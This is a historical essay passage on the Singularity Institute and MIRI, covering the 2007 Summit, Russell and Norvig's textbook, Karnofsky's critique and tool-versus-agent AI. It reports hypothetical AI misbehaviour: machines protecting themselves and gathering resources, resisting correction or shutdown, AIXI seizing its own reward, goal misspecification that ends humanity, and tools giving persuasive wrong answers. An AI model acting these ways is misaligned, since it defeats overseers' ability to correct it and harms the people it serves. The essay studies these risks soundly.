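The Summit was the institute's main attempt to put its concerns before outsiders. In August 2007 its director offered tickets at $50 to attract a large audience, saying that such an event would normally cost hundreds (Emerson, 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*). *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007) put the turnout at about 1,000 people, with more than 40 media outlets represented, while *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) put it at about 600.

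Brooks, who seven years later called worry about evil AI a waste of time, gave the opening keynote at the 2007 Singularity Summit. According to *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007), he wanted people to think of the singularity as a period, not an event. He thought nobody would build a powerful AI by accident, just as nobody would build a 747 by accident in the back yard. He also compared people speculating about AI in 2007 to the crowds who saw the first hot-air balloons over Paris in 1783. Those crowds could not have foreseen aircraft noise or crowded skies, and he thought the world would likewise have changed by the time AI arrived.

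The balloon comparison is a good argument against detailed scenarios, but a weaker one against Omohundro, who claimed at the same Summit only that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Brooks was also more open to advanced AI than his later posts suggest. According to *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), every future he sketched included general AI, except one in which people turn out not to be clever enough to build it. He pointed out that robot cars at Stanford went from a few metres in six hours in 1979 to 200 kilometres in 2005.

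Norvig also preferred "a period, not a point". *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007) reported that he had searched Google Scholar for papers containing both "AI" and "unlike previous", and found that authors had claimed breakthroughs in much the same way since 1968. He concluded that no major discovery was imminent, but deep learning transformed image recognition in 2012. His test measures how often authors say their work is new, which may be the same in a quiet decade as in a revolutionary one.

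He also doubted that progress was accelerating. World economic output had grown by a steady 1.6% a year for a century, doubling about every 44 years, and life expectancy had also risen steadily. Kurzweil replied that he was talking about information technology, and that output figures don't capture improvements in quality. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, about $7,800 in 2007 prices, while a far more capable iMac cost $1,149.

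In his talk, Yudkowsky separated three ideas that people call the singularity: Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and Good's intelligence explosion. He said that none of them requires the others. Norvig's figures count against accelerating change, but Good's argument concerns what happens after people build a machine that can design machines, so it is compatible with steady growth before then. Norvig and Brooks had therefore mostly argued with Kurzweil. In Norvig's question session, the recorded question from a fellow speaker came from Brooks, who asked whether Google's huge systems had done anything surprising.

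In an essay that IEET, an institute on the ethics of new technology, carried in 2010, Goertzel praised the Singularity Institute for inviting speakers who strongly disagreed with it. The Summit's most useful result for academic debate was Chalmers's paper. But the format was poorly suited to resolving disagreements, because each speaker had only a slot and a few questions, and nobody had to reply to anyone else's argument.

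### The textbook

In 2009 Russell and Norvig published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook in the field. They mention Friendly AI in the first chapter, with references to Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and return to it in a section on ethics and risk. That section gives a paragraph or two to each of five risks, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to a sixth, that success in AI might end the human race. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 LessWrong post, quotes the passages.

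Russell and Norvig named three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than other software. It could misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening. Its designers could give it the wrong goal. Or its learning could lead to behaviour that nobody intended. They considered this last danger the most serious and the only one unique to AI, and used Good's intelligence explosion to explain it.

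Their example of a wrong goal is a machine that is supposed to minimise human suffering over time:

score = −(suffering in year 1 + suffering in year 2 + suffering in year 3 + …)

People always find some way to suffer, so every year with people lowers the score, while a year without them adds zero. The best plan by this measure is to end the human race at once. The designers wanted to improve people's lives, but their formula gives no value to the lives themselves. Any student who has learned how such scores work can check this reasoning, whereas Yudkowsky's story about smiley faces depends on a guess about what a machine would learn.

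LessWrong readers were delighted with Russell and Norvig's passage. One called it the biggest boost to the legitimacy of Friendly AI that they could think of. Another compared it with Yudkowsky's chapter and questioned its description of his challenge as one of "mechanism design" under a system of checks and balances. In an earlier chapter, Russell and Norvig had used the term for writing the rules under which several self-interested agents interact, but Yudkowsky was concerned with the design of a single AI. This reader, who preferred Russell and Norvig's version, suspected that they had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him. A third reader thought they had simplified his idea for beginners.

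Yudkowsky's contact with Norvig may have influenced the passage somewhat. Yudkowsky said in November 2009 that Norvig had mainly been interested in how to specify an AI's goals, and that they had hardly discussed a hard takeoff. Russell's interest was older than the Singularity Institute. He recalled in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) had ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. The 2009 edition still mostly described what Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had written. The fourth edition (2020) discussed the problem of aligning machines with human aims in its introduction, in Russell and Norvig's own voice.

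The textbook appeared in the same year as the AAAI panel's report and treated the subject more carefully. But only two people wrote it, and one of them, Norvig, had doubted at the Summit that a breakthrough was near. So a researcher could expect slow progress and still think the problem belonged in an introductory course.

### Whom AAAI invited

There is no sign that AAAI invited the Singularity Institute or FHI to its panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names the 25 people who took part but not everyone AAAI asked, so someone from either group could have declined. Yudkowsky is unlikely to have done so, since he believed a few months later that the panelists did not know he existed.

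Horvitz and Selman described the panelists as leading AI researchers, and nobody at the institute met that standard. The panel could still have heard from a non-member, and Omohundro, a former computer science professor, would have been an easy choice. Thrun, a panelist, had also spoken at a Summit, so at least one member knew of the institute.

The institute could have written to the address AAAI listed for comments on the study, but Yudkowsky had contacted none of the panelists.

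### What the institute published

Yudkowsky had told Hanson that people should judge reasons, not authority. But a researcher with a full-time job needs some way to decide whose reasons to read, and usually relies on publication in a journal or at a conference.

By that measure the institute had achieved little. Its main academic publications before 2012 were two chapters by Yudkowsky in the 2008 Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks and a few conference papers, including one on human values at the 2011 conference on AGI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) contributed a chapter on the evidence for an intelligence explosion to the collection that reprinted the AAAI panel's report, so its readers could compare the two positions three years after the panel had reported. None of these publications appeared in a leading AI journal or at one of the field's main conferences.

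The institute's supporters also pointed to praise from individuals. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, told Karnofsky about an FHI conference in Oxford. Moshe Looks, who worked on general AI at Google, had advised developers there to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right" (GiveWell, 2011). The praise was sincere and came from someone in industry, but as an AGI researcher Looks was already closer to the institute than most of his profession.

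Another supposed success is doubtful. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that, after talking with people from the institute, Marcus Hutter had realised that his ideal agent AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. A LessWrong member later asked Hutter about this and reported that he denied saying so.

### Karnofsky's criticism

Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking him to assess it. In June 2010 GiveWell published his doubts and his plan to attend that year's Summit to learn more (GiveWell 2010). In February 2011 he interviewed the institute's staff. According to his notes (Karnofsky 2011), its president, Michael Vassar, was then working on a panel of recognised experts who would sort out the research on questions such as diet.

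In May 2012 Karnofsky posted a long critique on LessWrong. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, so he was not dismissing the subject. His complaints about the organisation were these:

- It had published an enormous amount of argument but no clear, concise case that answered basic objections.
- Few impressive people endorsed its views. Thiel and Kurzweil supported it, but Karnofsky had seen them speak at Summits and thought they disagreed with it about the danger.
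- It avoided "feedback loops", meaning results that would tell it whether it was right, such as a useful invention or the approval of demanding outsiders.
- Its staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational, without good evidence.
- It published little for its size and spent much of its time on blog posts and training in rationality.
- Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget.

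Karnofsky wrote that when others rejected the institute's arguments, it seemed to conclude that they reasoned badly, when it should have sharpened or re-examined the arguments. A group that thinks this way will struggle to learn from its critics, because it treats each rejection as more evidence that they reason badly.

Karnofsky applied the same standard to Friendly AI. Suppose the institute designed an AI, wrote what it considered an airtight argument that the AI was safe, and had a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world check it. He still put the chance of a disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

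He preferred a different kind of machine, which he called a tool, and his example was Google Maps. Both a tool and an agent compare possible actions, and they differ in the last step:

tool: find the action with the highest score, then show it to the user with the reasons

agent: find the action with the highest score, then carry it out

Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could work like Google Maps, which displays the best route for the driver to take or ignore, and that people could use a very intelligent tool of this kind to help design a safe agent. He complained that the institute had never explained why advanced AI would have to be an agent. He noticed that Omohundro had assumed it by defining an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them.

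### The replies

In reply to the point about tools, Yudkowsky argued that the inside of a powerful tool would look much like the inside of an agent, so its designers would need the same skills. For example, if a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check the claim. They then have to trust the tool or reward it for answers they find understandable, and those answers can be convincing but wrong. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described a related problem. A machine that scores well when its predictions come true has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and bring the bank down.

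These are problems for a machine that considers its effect on the user when choosing an answer. Google Maps does not, so Karnofsky was right that a tool can be much safer, and Yudkowsky did not completely deny the difference. His stronger argument was against the claim that most software waits for human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds because a person would be too slow. A system administrator agreed in the comments, saying that he would write a program to answer a question and let it act without him once it answered reliably. In the 2020s, companies similarly let their chatbots run code and operate websites.

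Yudkowsky also argued that tool AI was not an obvious solution, since McCarthy, Minsky, Good and Norvig had not proposed it, and that the institute had not been negligent in leaving it out. This is a weak answer to Karnofsky, who had found an unsupported premise in the institute's main argument. The premise needed a defence whether or not anyone else had questioned it.

Muehlhauser, who had become executive director only months before, conceded far more. After reading a draft of the critique, he agreed that its complaints were either correct or had not yet been clearly answered in the institute's writing. He admitted that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He considered the pages in Russell and Norvig's textbook better than celebrity support, and noted that the textbook left out the much larger academic field of machine ethics. He thought commercial products would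 distract from the institute's work, and that it was hard to get tight feedback on a forecast about the next thirty years.

Reviewers could not have determined whether the institute's forecast was true, but that does not excuse the lack of peer review. They could still have told the institute if its argument was missing a premise, as Karnofsky did.

According to the comments, when Muehlhauser took over the institute and phoned its advisers, most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. This candour impressed some readers. Another was troubled that the institute had neglected standard advice on running a charity, and asked whether it might also have neglected the basics in its disagreements with mainstream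 AI researchers.

### What changed

The institute had begun some changes before Karnofsky's critique. Muehlhauser and a new development director had arrived in September 2011, and the institute had already published a strategic plan, started monthly reports and begun moving its rationality training into a separate organisation. Karnofsky credited the new leadership with an interest in transparency. His critique therefore wasn't responsible for all the changes that followed, though it made them harder to delay.

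At the end of 2012 the institute handed the Summit over to Singularity University, a company co-founded by Kurzweil. The next month it dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It also turned from recruiting supporters to mathematical research. At its first workshop, in November 2012, four people worked on how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Later workshops brought in outside academics, such as the mathematical physicist John Baez in December 2013. The participants came mainly from mathematics, logic and theoretical computer science, so the workshops did little to connect MIRI with the people then making neural networks work.

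In January 2015 MIRI researchers and Armstrong of FHI presented a paper at a workshop of AAAI's annual conference. The paper was about how to build a machine that does not resist correction or shutdown, the problem Omohundro had raised with his chess robot. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, but this was a technical paper presented to the society whose panel had set loss of control aside six years earlier.

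Karnofsky stayed in touch, and in *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky said that he had seen little from him on the subject. Karnofsky replied that he was interested in global catastrophes in general and did not sharply distinguish human extinction from other catastrophes. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that grew out of GiveWell's work, granted MIRI $500,000 while stating strong reservations about its research.

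### The incentives

For a mainstream researcher, the main risk of contact was to their reputation. Brooks and Norvig shared the 2007 Singularity Summit programme with Peter Voss, the founder of an AI company, who told the audience that machines as capable as people would almost certainly exist in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. The programme of *Singularity Summit 2009* put Salamon's talk on the intelligence explosion alongside one on a "conscious pilot" in the brain. Press coverage could make the association look worse. According to Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report on the 2012 Summit, the speakers foresaw an inevitable future in which everyone lives forever and people merge with machines. Even a supporter on LessWrong was embarrassed to mention the Singularity Institute's full name, because "singularity" suggested "crazy".

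Concerns about funding also made researchers more cautious. Barney Pell, who ran the search company Powerset, told the 2007 Summit that most AI researchers avoided general AI because it was very difficult and hard to get funded. A researcher who warned that the field might destroy humanity would be warning about work that funders already considered far-fetched. AGI researchers were already complaining that the institute's warnings would cost them funding.

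The mainstream researchers who made contact were generally established enough that accepting an odd invitation could not do them much harm. Russell, Norvig and Brooks all had secure positions and long records. A doctoral student who wanted a job in computer vision had more to lose, and no hiring committee would have counted a talk at the Summit in their favor.

The institute also had less incentive to write academic papers. Muehlhauser estimated that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, so he thought the institute had been right to build a movement first. It did this most effectively through Yudkowsky's blog posts, his popular Harry Potter fan fiction and the Summit. A blog post could bring in readers, donors and recruits within days, while a paper took months. Reviewers at an AI conference would probably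 have rejected an argument without a theorem or a program, and few of the institute's donors would have read an accepted paper.

The institute did try to reward academic work. According to one commenter on Karnofsky's critique, its visiting fellows programme had a points system that gave credit for conference papers, but also for karma, the votes members receive on LessWrong. Karma was far easier to earn, and it came from people who already shared most of the institute's assumptions.

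FHI faced a different choice because Bostrom and his colleagues were philosophers at a university. Philosophy journals publish careful arguments about things that do not exist yet, and papers advanced their careers. Muehlhauser saw the two organisations as complementary, with FHI providing credibility and the institute free to do things the mainstream considered weird. This division of labour was efficient, but it meant that the academic version of the argument went mainly to philosophers rather than to people building AI.

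### Studies of the community

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) later studied the AI safety community that grew out of these circles. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes overlapping groups whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. It covers web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. On this account, people learn the subject from the same community that later judges their work. The points system for visiting fellows was an early, small example of this.

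Their account fits what Karnofsky saw in 2012, but it has two limits as an explanation of the period before 2016. First, they examined a much larger and richer community, with members in major companies and governments, while the institute had a budget of about half a million dollars in 2009. Second, academic AI also trains its own recruits and reviews its own papers, and the AAAI panel's members came from the field whose safety they were judging. Such insularity is a reason to want outside checks on a group's claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

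*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the separation between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as social bias. It covered 6,442 papers from twelve leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the groups were of equal size and people chose partners at random. But the study compared two kinds of critics of AI, both of which published at the mainstream conferences where the Singularity Institute had published nothing.
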